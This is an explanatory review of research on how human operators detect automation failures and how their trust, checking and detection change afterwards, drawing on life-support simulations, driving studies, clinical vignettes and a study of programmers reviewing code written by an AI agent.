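# How detection and trust recover after an operator notices the first automation failure

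## What changes when an operator notices that automation has failed?

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. People supervise much of it. Pilots watch autopilots, control-room staff watch plants that regulate their own pressures and temperatures, and programmers review code that an AI agent has written. Researchers call this work supervisory control and the person who does it the operator. Operators have nothing to correct for most of a shift, and they often miss the rare breakdowns and wrong answers they are there to catch.

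Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments on why operators miss automation failures. Other experiments study what operators do after they notice a failure and have to keep working with the automation. An operator may trust it less, watch it more closely, take over the work herself, or do none of these. These reactions can fade at different rates, and whether she catches the next failure is a separate question.

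### The operator's job and the first failure

The laboratory task in Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gives a fair picture of the work. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a remote space capsule. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range. Nine kinds of malfunction can disrupt them, such as a leaking or blocked valve. When one occurs, a master alarm lights up and an automated aid displays a diagnosis. The student can accept the diagnosis at once or test it by opening tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough for most malfunctions. But testing takes time away from other duties, such as recording the carbon dioxide value every minute, and that time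 looks wasted if the aid has been right every time so far.

The first-failure effect is the tendency of operators monitoring automation to miss, or notice late, the first error after a run of correct performance, and to do better once they have met one. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman studied the simplest case, one failure in a whole session, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). One group did tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring together in a flight simulation. These participants were worse at catching the single automation failure than at catching engine malfunctions under manual control. More of them caught the failure when it occurred in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than when it occurred in the last ten. A group that only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods.

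Competing work thus seems to cause much of the trouble. It cannot cause all of it, because people who did only a simple visual watching task also missed more towards the end, apparently because their attention tired. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported a similar pattern in 1993. After about 20 minutes, operators with several tasks caught far fewer failures if the automation's reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, operators caught failures very efficiently in both cases.

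### Names for what goes wrong

An operator who follows wrong advice from the automation makes a commission error. In the life-support task, for example, an operator might order a repair for a leaking valve because the aid diagnosed a leak, when the valve is actually blocked. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. In two earlier experiments with versions of the same task, summarised by Manzey and his co-authors, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other made a commission error by following a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not verified the diagnosis properly. Only a minority of the participants who had checked all the necessary readings followed the aid.

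Two broader terms describe the habits behind such errors. Complacency means checking the automation less than the situation calls for, and automation bias means relying on the automation's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Definitions differ between sources. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, as cited in Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019), defines complacency as a state of self-satisfaction that may lead a pilot to stop being vigilant. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias with incorrect advice and complacency with missing advice. Parasuraman and Manzey separate the two less sharply in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), where automation bias produces both omission and commission errors and both habits come from overlapping processes of attention.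 They also conclude that simple practice does not cure complacency and that both experts and novices show it.

Calling an operator "complacent" implies that she checked less than she should have. A missed failure alone does not prove this, because an operator with four instruments to watch will sometimes be looking at the wrong one, however sensibly she divides her time.

### Trust, reliance, checking and detection

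Suppose a driver has used a navigation app for a year without trouble, and then it directs her onto a road that closed months ago. She tells a friend that she trusts the app less, but she uses it again the next day because she doesn't know the way. For a week she also glances at the road signs. Then the app picks the wrong exit at a junction that has no sign, and she takes it. Her trust fell and she checked the app more, but she relied on it as much as before and was no better at detecting its errors.

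Trust is the operator's belief that the automation will perform well, and experimenters usually measure it with a rating or a bet. Lee and See define trust more strictly as an attitude, which is based on beliefs about the system and shapes the operator's intention to use it. The operator then acts on that intention if circumstances permit. For most experiments, the distinction between attitude and behaviour matters a great deal, but the distinction between belief and attitude matters little because a single rating on a seven-point scale can hardly separate them.

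Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the automation in control or following its advice. Lee and See list several reasons why it need not follow trust. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance, which they call dependence. The correlation across people was quite low on average, so people who gave higher trust ratings did not necessarily use the automation more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A sharp drop in a trust rating after a failure is therefore weak evidence about what the operator will do next.

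Operators sometimes rely on automation as much after it fails as they did before. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students sorted characters into letters and numbers while steadying a drifting marker, and could hand the sorting to an automated system. The proportion who used it did not fall after it failed, but only 35% had used it under normal conditions and 50% under high workload, so there was not much reliance to lose. In a follow-on experiment with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period in which it was failing, which is harder to explain by low initial use.

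Checking, which some papers call verification or monitoring, means looking at independent information to verify what the automation did or advised. Experimenters measure it by, for example, counting the readings a student opens before accepting a diagnosis, or recording the share of time a driver's eyes spend on the road. Detection is noticing that the automation has failed or given a wrong answer, and experimenters measure it by the share of failures caught or the time taken to catch them. Checking and detection are only loosely linked. Manzey and his co-authors found signs of three routes to a commission error. Some participants never opened the readings that would have exposed the wrong diagnosis. Others opened them but discounted them. Still others had the contradictory reading on the screen but did not register it, an effect the paper likens to looking without seeing. Resolving to check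 more would help only the participants who never opened the readings.

### A failure has to come to light

A failure can change an operator's trust or checking only if she finds out about it. She may catch it by comparing the automation's output with something else, or miss it and learn of it later from its consequences. In the life-support task, a wrong repair order leaves the warning light red, and the student must control the subsystem by hand until a correct repair goes through. Since a repair takes 60 seconds, the student finds out about bad advice within about a minute. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* found out much later. Lee and See recount that the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

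An operator may never notice that automation has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code failed the experimenters' checks and a comment pointed to the problem, so the failure was visible. In others, the code was wrong but passed the checks, so participants could find the error only by inspecting or testing the code themselves. The paper calls this a silent defect. Participants submitted 43 tasks with the silent defect unresolved, and in 34 of them they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. These participants had no reason to trust the agent less or to check its next piece of work more carefully, because as far as they knew it had done well.

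In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user described the opposite case. The user said that discovering an AI had cited a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted them to verify more. The fabricated citation and the silent defects were both plausible errors by a generally capable system, but they differed in that only the citation was discovered.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared people's reliance on AI assistants with and without feedback. Participants talked with assistants that were helpful, unhelpful or mixed. In one experiment, they received feedback after each conversation, and their reliance on the different assistants diverged as the feedback accumulated. A second experiment used the same materials but withheld the feedback. Although these participants reported that the helpful assistant had been wrong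 less often than the other two, the assistants' success in persuading them showed no systematic change from trial to trial, regardless of how helpful each assistant had been.

The number of failures an operator notices can therefore differ from the number an experimenter records. Someone who missed three errors and caught the fourth has experienced one failure, as far as trust and checking are concerned. How to interpret behavior reported "after the first failure" depends largely on whether participants who missed the failure were later told about it. Dissanayake and colleagues, for example, showed participants the results of their first three tasks before the next three began, which revealed defects they had missed.

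### Three things called recovery

Detection recovers when operators who missed the first failure catch later ones. Trust recovers when it rises again after falling, which usually takes longer than the fall. Checking increases after the failure, so its recovery is a return to the old low level. Better detection and restored trust seem desirable, but the drop in checking is a loss because it leaves operators about as exposed to the next error as they were to the first.

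After an operator notices a failure, reported trust and visual attention both change, but they may recover at different speeds. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people rode in a simulated car that drove itself on a motorway while they were free to watch YouTube on a tablet. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers rated their trust eight times per drive, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked. Trust dropped immediately after the failure, then rose over several ratings. Drivers shifted their gaze to the road and returned it to the tablet once the car was steady again, with no comparable delay. However, the gaze data came in one-minute blocks, and the paper leaves open whether the difference in pace is real.

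Ebinger and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance "fully recover", meaning that drivers believed in the car again and went back to watching videos. They consider the recovery time a drawback, because a wary driver forgoes the benefits of the automation, and they recommend designs that would help drivers readjust. That view is reasonable when the fault has gone away, as it had in the simulator, but a driver on a real motorway does not know whether it has.

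### Recovery to what level?

Any claim of recovery compares the operator's present state with some baseline, and there are at least four to choose from.

The obvious baseline for recovery is the operator's own level before the failure. Ebinger and colleagues set each driver's last trust rating before the failure at 100% and measured the fall relative to that, because trust builds up during a drive and a driver who trusts the car more has more trust to lose. This baseline is valid only while conditions stay the same. The same drivers gave an average trust rating of 5.72 out of 7 on a sunny drive and 3.77 on one with heavy rain, slight swerves and part of their pay apparently at stake. A more basic problem with using this baseline for checking is that operators miss failures at their pre-failure level, so a return to it should not count as success.

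Operators tire and gain practice over a session whether or not the automation fails. Comparing operators who noticed a failure with operators who never encountered one shows how much of a change would have happened anyway.

A more demanding standard for detection is whether an operator who has seen automation fail notices faults as well as someone working under manual control. Molloy and Parasuraman compared the automated condition with manual monitoring in this way. The standard doesn't apply to trust, because manual control involves no automation to trust.

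The final level is the one that the automation's true reliability warrants. Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between trust and capability. Trust above the warranted level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Suppose a system gives 199 right answers and then a wrong one, for a record of 99.5%. If the error was a fluke, trust should barely fall and should soon recover. If the error came from a sensor that is still broken, returning to the old level of trust is overtrust. The warranted level of checking also depends on how much time and effort a check takes and how much harm an undetected error would do.

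The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion about whether the effect of a failure lasts. For example, operators might open 60% of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis before a failure, 90% straight afterwards and 65% an hour later, while a group that never met a failure drifted from 60% to 45%. The operators' extra checking has nearly gone compared with their own earlier behaviour, but they still check 20 percentage points more than the comparison group. If the task calls for opening every reading, they were complacent before the failure and still are.

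## Are operators better at catching the second failure than the first?

It is hard to compare fairly how an operator handles the first and second automation failures, because she has had more practice by the second and the two may not be equally difficult. A fairer comparison gives two groups of operators the same failure at the same point in their work, when only one group has seen the automation fail before. Manzey and colleagues did this in the second experiment of their 2012 paper. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) had given a shorter account of the same experiment. Students who had already met one wrong diagnosis from the automation were less likely to follow the next, but the numbers are so small that the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

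### The design of the experiment

The participants were 88 engineering students working on the simulated life-support system. Once a student confirmed the diagnosis, this version of the diagnostic aid also sent the repair order and stabilized the affected subsystem by itself. The student's main decision was therefore whether to confirm at once or check the readings first.

The students spent about four hours on the first day learning to identify and manage seven faults without any aid. On the second day they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed continued. They first used the aid on the third day, in a short practice run in which it made no mistakes. The experimenters told them that it was highly but not perfectly reliable and warned them always to cross-check its diagnoses. Students who later followed a wrong diagnosis therefore knew how to find the fault themselves and that the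 aid could be wrong.

The experimenters randomly assigned 22 students to each of four groups. In group 1, the aid gave five correct diagnoses over half an hour and then a wrong one. In group 3, it gave 20 correct diagnoses over two hours and then a wrong one. Groups 2 and 4 followed the same two schedules, but the aid also gave them a wrong diagnosis at the start. The experimenters had told all the students to expect five half-hour blocks, and the students could not tell when the session was about to end.

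A student in group 2 or group 4 could learn from the opening failure even if she missed it, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. These groups therefore mix students who caught the error with students who found out about it from the alarm. Manzey and colleagues do not report how many students followed the opening advice. The two kinds of student might well react differently, since one has just seen her own checking succeed and the other has just seen it fail.

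### How many students followed the last wrong diagnosis

| Group | Wrong diagnosis at the start | Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) |
| 2 | Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 3 | No | 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| 4 | Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |

Among students for whom the final failure was the first, 9 of 44 (20.5%) made a commission error, compared with 2 of 44 (4.5%) among those for whom it was the second. The difference is 15.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 30.3, Newcombe's method). The data are about as consistent with a benefit that would hardly matter in practice as with one that would prevent nearly a third of operators from making the error.

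Manzey and colleagues report a chi-square test with a p-value below 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which is safer with so few errors, gives 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05. One more error among the students with an earlier failure would have raised that p-value to about 0.12. On its own, this result would be weak evidence. Manzey and colleagues note that it agrees with an earlier experiment in which students experienced failures of the aid during training. However, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, found that experiencing missed alarms in training reduced omission errors but not commission errors.

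In the other experiment in the 2012 paper, 13 of 14 students working without an aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly, an error rate of 7%, while 18 of 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. A rough comparison of that 7% with the 4.5% error rate on a second failure suggests that detection recovered fully. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different schedules and only one student in the manual group made an error.

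First-failure rates also vary between experiments for no obvious reason. Each of the 42 students with an aid had one of three versions. Of the 14 whose version matched the one in the later experiment, 5 (36%) made the error, compared with 20.5% there. A drop from 20.5% to 4.5% would mean little between separate experiments, but it means more here because the experimenters assigned students to the four groups at random and gave all four the same training.

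### Could practice explain the gain?

Ordinary practice is an unlikely explanation in this experiment, because students with an earlier failure had handled only one more fault than their comparison group. Counting the final failure, students handled six faults in group 1 and seven in group 2, and 21 in group 3 and 22 in group 4.

Students get better at this task with practice, but slowly. In the other experiment, the manual group got 87% of diagnoses right at the first attempt in its first 40-minute block and averaged 91% over the next three blocks, which contained 18 more faults. Since accuracy rose by only about four points with that much practice, practice on a single fault should not account for a 16-point gain.

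The extra fault differed from the others in a way that complicates the comparison. Students who rejected the opening diagnosis, or accepted it and saw the alarm stay red, had to find the true cause themselves. Students in groups 1 and 3 did not have to do this before the final failure, because the aid was right every time until then. The opening failure therefore also gave students a short refresher in unaided diagnosis and an example of how the readings look when they contradict the aid. The experiment could not separate the effect of this refresher from that of being misled, because it had no group that opened with a fault and no advice.

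Students also had good reason to be more cautious after one failure, because they had seen the aid make so few diagnoses. By the time the last fault arrived, a student in group 2 had seen the aid fail once in six diagnoses, and a student in group 4 once in 21. Operators of real systems may meet their first failure after months or years of correct performance, when a single error is a much smaller part of the record. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours in the laboratory can only imitate processes that take months or years at work, and that they cannot say how this affects the size of the effects they found.

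### Does the protection wear off?

The benefit of an early failure also seems to have mostly worn off within two hours. In the table, an early failure cut the number of errors from six to none when there were five correct diagnoses before the final failure, but only from three to two when there were 20.

The four groups are much too small to support this. In a group of 22 students, no errors is consistent with a true error rate of up to 15%, and two errors with a rate of 1% to 29% (exact 95% intervals). Fisher's test comparing the two groups with an early failure gives a p-value of 0.49. An experimenter would need about 165 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 9%.

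The benefit of an early failure shrank from six errors to one, and three of the five errors lost are due to the students with no early failure, who made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. If a long run of success breeds complacency, they should have made more. The drop may be chance, or students in group 3 may have become quicker to notice an odd value because they had spent an hour and a half longer reading the gauges. If practice helped group 3, it should have helped group 4 as much, and that gain could have hidden some fading of the early lesson.

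Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses on commission errors, but with these numbers they could easily have missed one. Other work suggests that better detection after a failure may fade quickly. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an AI coding agent visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed one task correctly in between.

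### More readings opened, in no more time

Students who had seen the aid fail checked it slightly more, which may explain the drop in errors. Manzey and colleagues identified the readings needed to verify each diagnosis beyond doubt and counted how many of them students opened before confirming it. Students in group 3, who had seen no early failure, opened 92.0% of the necessary readings, compared with 97.4% in group 4, who had seen one. Group 3 therefore skipped 8.0% of the necessary readings, about three times the 2.6% that group 4 skipped. Neither group changed measurably over the four blocks.

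The count covers only faults that the aid diagnosed correctly, so it reflects the students' routine habits rather than their reaction to a suspicious diagnosis. The time between the alarm and the decision shows no matching difference, since group 4 took no longer than group 3.

It is unclear whether the extra checking caused the drop in commission errors, although the paper says that near-perfect checking reduced the probability of an error. The checking figures come only from groups 3 and 4, which made almost the same number of errors (three and two). The large difference in errors was between groups 1 and 2, for which the paper reports no checking figures. An early failure went with more checking in one pair of groups and with fewer errors across all four, but the experiment never clearly shows both effects in the same students.

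Opening the right readings did not guarantee that a student would catch the wrong diagnosis. The experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened and how the critical values related to one another. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had left out at least one necessary reading and 5 had opened all of them.

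Four of those five could not correctly report what had been on the screen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fourth had looked at two values but could not recall how they compared. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and could give no clear reason.

It is less likely that these students saw the values properly and forgot them, or filled the gap in their memory with whatever fitted the diagnosis they had just accepted, because the questions came immediately and only 4 of the 77 students who had caught the error had similar gaps in recall. The paper's other experiment gives some independent support, because it measured time instead of memory. Of the 18 students there who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every necessary reading. Students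 who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had during correct diagnoses, as would be expected if they had noticed a value that did not fit, while students who missed it spent the same time per reading as before.

An earlier failure could therefore help by leading a student to open readings she would have skipped, or to take in readings she would have opened anyway. If the second effect is larger, a count of opened readings will understate how much the failure changed her. The paper does not break down by group how the errors arose, and the students who had experienced an early failure made only two errors, too few for a breakdown to show much.

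### Trust took a different course

Students in groups 3 and 4 also rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale from "not at all" to "absolutely". The experimenters disguised the question's purpose by including it in a list of 18 about various parts of the system. Both groups began with fairly high trust. In group 3, trust rose over three blocks of correct diagnoses, then fell sharply after the failure at the end, to slightly below its starting level. In group 4, trust was still well below its starting level at the end of the first block, despite five correct diagnoses since the aid's opening error. It rose slowly over the next two blocks and fell again after the second failure, but by less than it did after a first failure.

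Manzey and colleagues conclude that about 20 correct diagnoses made up for one early failure. Reichenbach and colleagues make the stronger statement that about 20 were needed to "completely compensate" for it. But both papers report that trust in group 4 never reached the level in group 3.

The two statements can both be true if they refer to different baselines. Group 4 may have returned to its own starting level of trust, which seems to be what "regaining the initial trust level" means in both papers. Group 3's trust had meanwhile risen above its starting level, because that group had seen only correct diagnoses. Students in group 4 would then have regained their initial trust but still trusted the aid less than they would have if it had not failed.

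The figure of 20 correct diagnoses is less well supported than either statement. Students rated their trust before each block and once more at the end, so the last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses, and the next came after 20 correct diagnoses and the second failure. Nobody measured trust between the 20th correct diagnosis and that failure, when it had supposedly recovered. The figure seems to come from the length of the schedule rather than from a measurement.

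The simulation stopped as soon as a student had made her decision, so the alarm could not stay red after a wrong repair. The five students who followed the final diagnosis, three in group 3 and two in group 4, may therefore have given their final ratings of the aid without knowing that it had just misled them, unless the questions about the readings made them suspicious. Since they were only five of 44 students, this can have made the final drop in ratings only slightly smaller.

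Group 4's trust in the aid had by then risen from block to block, while the students kept opening nearly all the readings. Asking them how they felt about the aid would have suggested that the early failure was affecting them less, even though their checking had not changed.

### When the second failure is of another kind

*The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance* (2014), by Clegg, Vieane and colleagues, used the same life-support simulation to study two failures in close succession. Participants first handled several routine faults with the help of an aid. The aid then failed when another fault occurred, and a second failure followed shortly afterwards. The first failure significantly impaired both diagnosis and management of the fault. Some participants had received instructions stressing engagement and accountability, but these made little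 difference. This is evidence that telling operators to pay attention does not remove the first-failure effect, but it does not establish how much they gain from having already experienced a failure.

Much the same team later reported figures for both failures in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance* (Clegg, Wickens and colleagues). To test whether people supervise automation worse at five in the morning than at five in the afternoon, they had 49 people work through four blocks of the life-support task. The aid was correct in the first two blocks. Ten minutes into the third, it gave a wrong diagnosis and the wrong steps for managing the fault. One minute into the fourth, a fault occurred and the aid gave no advice. Only about six minutes of running time separated the two failures.

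The experimenters scored accuracy as the share of a participant's repair orders that were correct, so someone who sent one wrong order and then the right one scored 0.5. Accuracy averaged 0.89 with the aid working, 0.17 at the first failure and 0.66 at the second. The affected gas was out of its safe range for 85 seconds with the aid working, 177 seconds at the first failure and 130 seconds at the second. Participants also took more diagnostic steps before their first repair order at the second failure than at the first.

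This apparently very large improvement is weak evidence that the participants had learned from the first failure, because the first failure was wrong advice and the second was missing advice. An operator who receives no diagnosis has no advice to follow and must open the readings, whether or not she has become more suspicious. Wickens and colleagues had already compared the two kinds of failure in separate groups of people experiencing their first failure, and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. Accuracy might therefore have risen from the third block to the fourth even if nobody had learned anything.

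Practice could also explain the gain, and is a much more serious possibility here than in the Berlin experiment. Participants had 30 to 40 minutes of slides and a five-minute practice block with one fault, whereas the Berlin students had four hours of training and a test. The first failure was probably one of the first times these participants had to find a fault without help, and the second gave them another try. Everyone met the two failures in the same order, so no group lost the aid in the fourth block without having been misled in the third. Such a group would have shown how much of the gain came from the first failure.

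Participants inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels before each fault at a rate that fell over the session, which hints that they did not simply watch the system more closely after being misled. However, the minute before the second failure is a short time in which to measure vigilance, and the alarm would have announced the fault anyway.

At the first failure, participants working at five in the morning took more diagnostic steps than they had when the aid was right, while those working in the afternoon treated the wrong advice exactly as they had correct advice. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. As with the Berlin students who opened every reading and still followed the aid, more checking did not reliably lead to a correct diagnosis.

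### When a failure teaches nothing about the next one

In the life-support task, operators can use the readings to tell whether the aid is right. Nurses and doctors often have no such test for an AI system's recommendation, so the second failure may be no easier for them to catch than the first. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians short descriptions of 21 fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it. They then learned whether it had been correct, and gained or lost ten points.

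The first four recommendations were correct and the fifth was wrong. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the fifth. Ten more wrong recommendations followed over the rest of the session, and participants accepted them on 346 of 680 occasions (51%). There is no sign here that participants caught later errors more often, even though they had more practice at the task by then, were told about every error immediately, and lost points for each one they accepted.

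These figures do not prove that the first error left people less careful. The patients differed, and the wrong recommendation in the fifth case may have been unusually easy to spot. The figure for the first error also rests on one decision per participant, while the later figure averages ten. Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections, which lowers the acceptance rates somewhat. A bigger limitation is that the system was unreliable. It was wrong in 11 of 21 cases, so participants had good reason to become suspicious early on.

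Participants were somewhat suspicious of wrong recommendations, rating them about 0.8 points lower for trust, on average, than correct ones on a seven-point scale. They accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. But they could tell the two apart only as well as their own medical knowledge and a short description allowed. Learning that the system had misdiagnosed one patient gave them a reason to doubt its recommendation for the next, who had a different complaint, but no new way to check it.

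## How long does the extra checking last?

In the life-support experiment, students who had seen the diagnostic aid fail were still opening nearly all the necessary readings after the aid had gone on to make 20 correct diagnoses. For the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues, the benefit of seeing an AI coding agent fail seemed to disappear once the agent had done one task correctly. The programmers' result is based on very few people, and the two experiments measured different things, so they may conflict less than they appear to.

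### After the coding agent visibly failed

Each of the 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks in two rounds of three. They asked the agent to write a function, and it put its code straight into their file. They could then read the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent or edit the file themselves. A solution had to pass hidden automatic checks before they could hand it in. The experimenters told them these checks covered only basic functionality, so a pass did not guarantee the code was right.

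In every round, the agent's code was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and failed visibly in the third. The visible failures were crude, such as a function that returned nothing. The silent defects were subtler. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance.

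In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, seeing the agent fail did not make people better overall at catching its next hidden mistake. The order of the three conditions differed between participants, so the researchers could compare silent defects that came before the round's visible failure with those that came after it. Participants noticed and corrected 38.9% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40% of those that came after. They also did not spend significantly longer on the task after a visible failure.

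The "before" group in this comparison includes defects that came after a participant had already seen the agent fail. Every participant met a visible failure in the first round, yet 18 of the 36 silent defects counted as "before" came in the second round. Only the other 18, out of 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, came before the participant had seen any visible failure. The comparison could therefore have missed a lasting benefit, because that benefit would also have applied to the 18 from the second round.

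Dissanayake and colleagues did find a difference when they split the "after" cases by what came in between. Participants resolved 12 of 24 cases (50%) straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) after a correct task. A permutation test, which reshuffles the participants between the two groups in every possible way, gave a gap as large by chance about one time in 22 (p = 0.046).

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Twelve of 24 and 1 of 11 make 13 of 35, or 37%, but the reported 40% requires 14. The paper also gives a p-value of 0.023 from Fisher's exact test, which matches 13 of 24 against 1 of 11, so the larger group's count is probably missing one resolved defect. The error hardly changes the result, though each defect matters in a sample this small.

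The 11 tasks in the gap condition came from only six people, each of whom kept the same order of conditions in both rounds, so the effect of order is hard to separate from their skill. Skill mattered a good deal in this study. Self-rated beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Two or three weak programmers among the six could have produced much of the difference. The permutation test allows for chance differences in skill, but it only just passes the usual threshold, and one more resolved defect among the six would have raised the Fisher p-value above 0.05.

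The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants resolved 75% of the silent defects in the billing task but only 8% in a task about merging overlapping class times, where the agent's code wrongly joined classes that ran back to back. Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing each outcome with the average for its task, and the difference remained (p = 0.020). But only two of the six tasks, one about equipment logs and one about a waiting list, appeared in both groups, so the adjustment rests on little overlap between them.

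The published counts are what one would expect if the three tasks in each set always came in the same order and only the type of defect varied. In that case, all 11 gap cases involved the equipment or waiting-list task. Participants resolved 9 of the 23 silent defects in those two tasks, so those who had just seen a visible failure must have resolved 8 of 12, compared with 1 of 11 for those who had a correct task in between. That looks like stronger evidence that the extra checking fades.

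But the same reconstruction suggests the opposite for the remaining people who had just seen a visible failure. On the billing task and one about class attendance, they resolved 4 or 5 of 12 silent defects, while participants who reached the same two tasks straight after correct code resolved 7 or 8 of 12. A recent failure thus went with much better detection on one pair of tasks and, if anything, slightly worse detection on the other. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which a failure makes people more vigilant and one success reverses the effect.

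Dissanayake and colleagues call their finding suggestive and say it does not establish how reliable or lasting the effect is. That seems right. The finding is a good reason to test whether scrutiny fades quickly, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how quickly.

### Finding out about one's own misses

A larger change came between the two rounds, when participants saw their first results. They had resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round, and they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

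| Stage reached on a silent-defect task | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic checks | 33 (91.7%) | 32 (91.4%) |
| Examined a risk that mattered for this task | 18 (50.0%) | 22 (62.9%) |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 (41.7%) | 20 (57.1%) |
| Recognised the defect | 11 (30.6%) | 19 (54.3%) |
| Resolved the defect by any route | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

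Participants were no more likely to do extra checking in the second round, but they seem to have aimed their checks better, and they understood the results better. In the first round, four of the 15 participants who produced evidence of a defect failed to see what it meant, compared with one of 20 in the second. After adjustment for differences between tasks, the increases in recognising and resolving defects were statistically significant, but the increases at the two earlier stages were not.

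The totals also let us calculate how many people improved after learning that they had missed the first silent defect. Of the 25 such people with a recorded outcome for the second defect, 12 caught it and 13 missed it. Of the 10 people who caught the first defect, six also caught the second.

Average confidence in solutions to the silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. In the second round, it was 4.22 for defects that participants resolved and 3.94 for those they did not. People caught more defects after seeing their results, but they were hardly better at telling whether they had caught one.

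Participants could well learn more from finding out about their own miss than from watching the agent fail. A visible failure shows that the agent can write broken code, but also that the automatic checks catch it, so a participant might reasonably trust a pass more afterward. The first-round results showed people that code could pass every check and still be wrong, which is what they needed to know for the next silent defect. One participant told the interviewers that failing a task they thought had gone well made them suspect "a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly.

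That remark also suggests a less encouraging explanation. Someone who suspects a trap has learned about the experiment, and may not check as carefully at work, where nobody plants defects on purpose. Practice could also explain the improvement. By the second round, participants had used the interface for three more tasks, had worked through one silent defect whether they noticed it or not, and had seen a visible failure. The experimenters showed everyone the results, so they had no comparison group to measure how much people improve without seeing them.

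For these reasons, comparing the 24-point rise between rounds with the one-point difference around a visible failure doesn't show that feedback works 24 times better than seeing a failure. To measure the effect of feedback, an experimenter would have to withhold the results from half the participants. Feedback on misses is clearly not enough in every setting. The nurses and physicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues got it after every case and still accepted about half of the wrong recommendations, perhaps because, unlike the programmers, they couldn't test the next recommendation.

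### Why checking may have lasted in the life-support task

In the life-support experiment, Manzey and colleagues found no measurable decline in checking, even among students who had seen only correct diagnoses. Twenty correct diagnoses in two hours were evidently not enough to make these students complacent, at least by this measure. The experiment was therefore a milder test of whether the extra checking lasts than it first appears, because ordinary checking lasted too. The general persistence of the students' checking still needs an explanation.

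One likely reason is that they knew exactly what to check, because each malfunction has its own symptoms. In the paper's other experiment, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, yet kept opening more than 90% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues describe this as optimising, meaning that the students had learned the least they could do without risking a wrong diagnosis.

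A programmer reviewing an agent's code has no such minimum. She has to imagine how a given function might go wrong and then devise a test for it. In 23 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own work. A programmer can keep making such checks indefinitely without ever exposing a defect.

Checking also took far more effort for the programmers than for the students. Students opened each reading with one click and usually needed only a few. Programmers who resolved a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Some of the extra time went on correcting the code, so the difference overstates the effort of checking, but that effort was still high. Some participants said so, and one explained, reasonably for a laboratory study, that the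 tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to warrant more effort.

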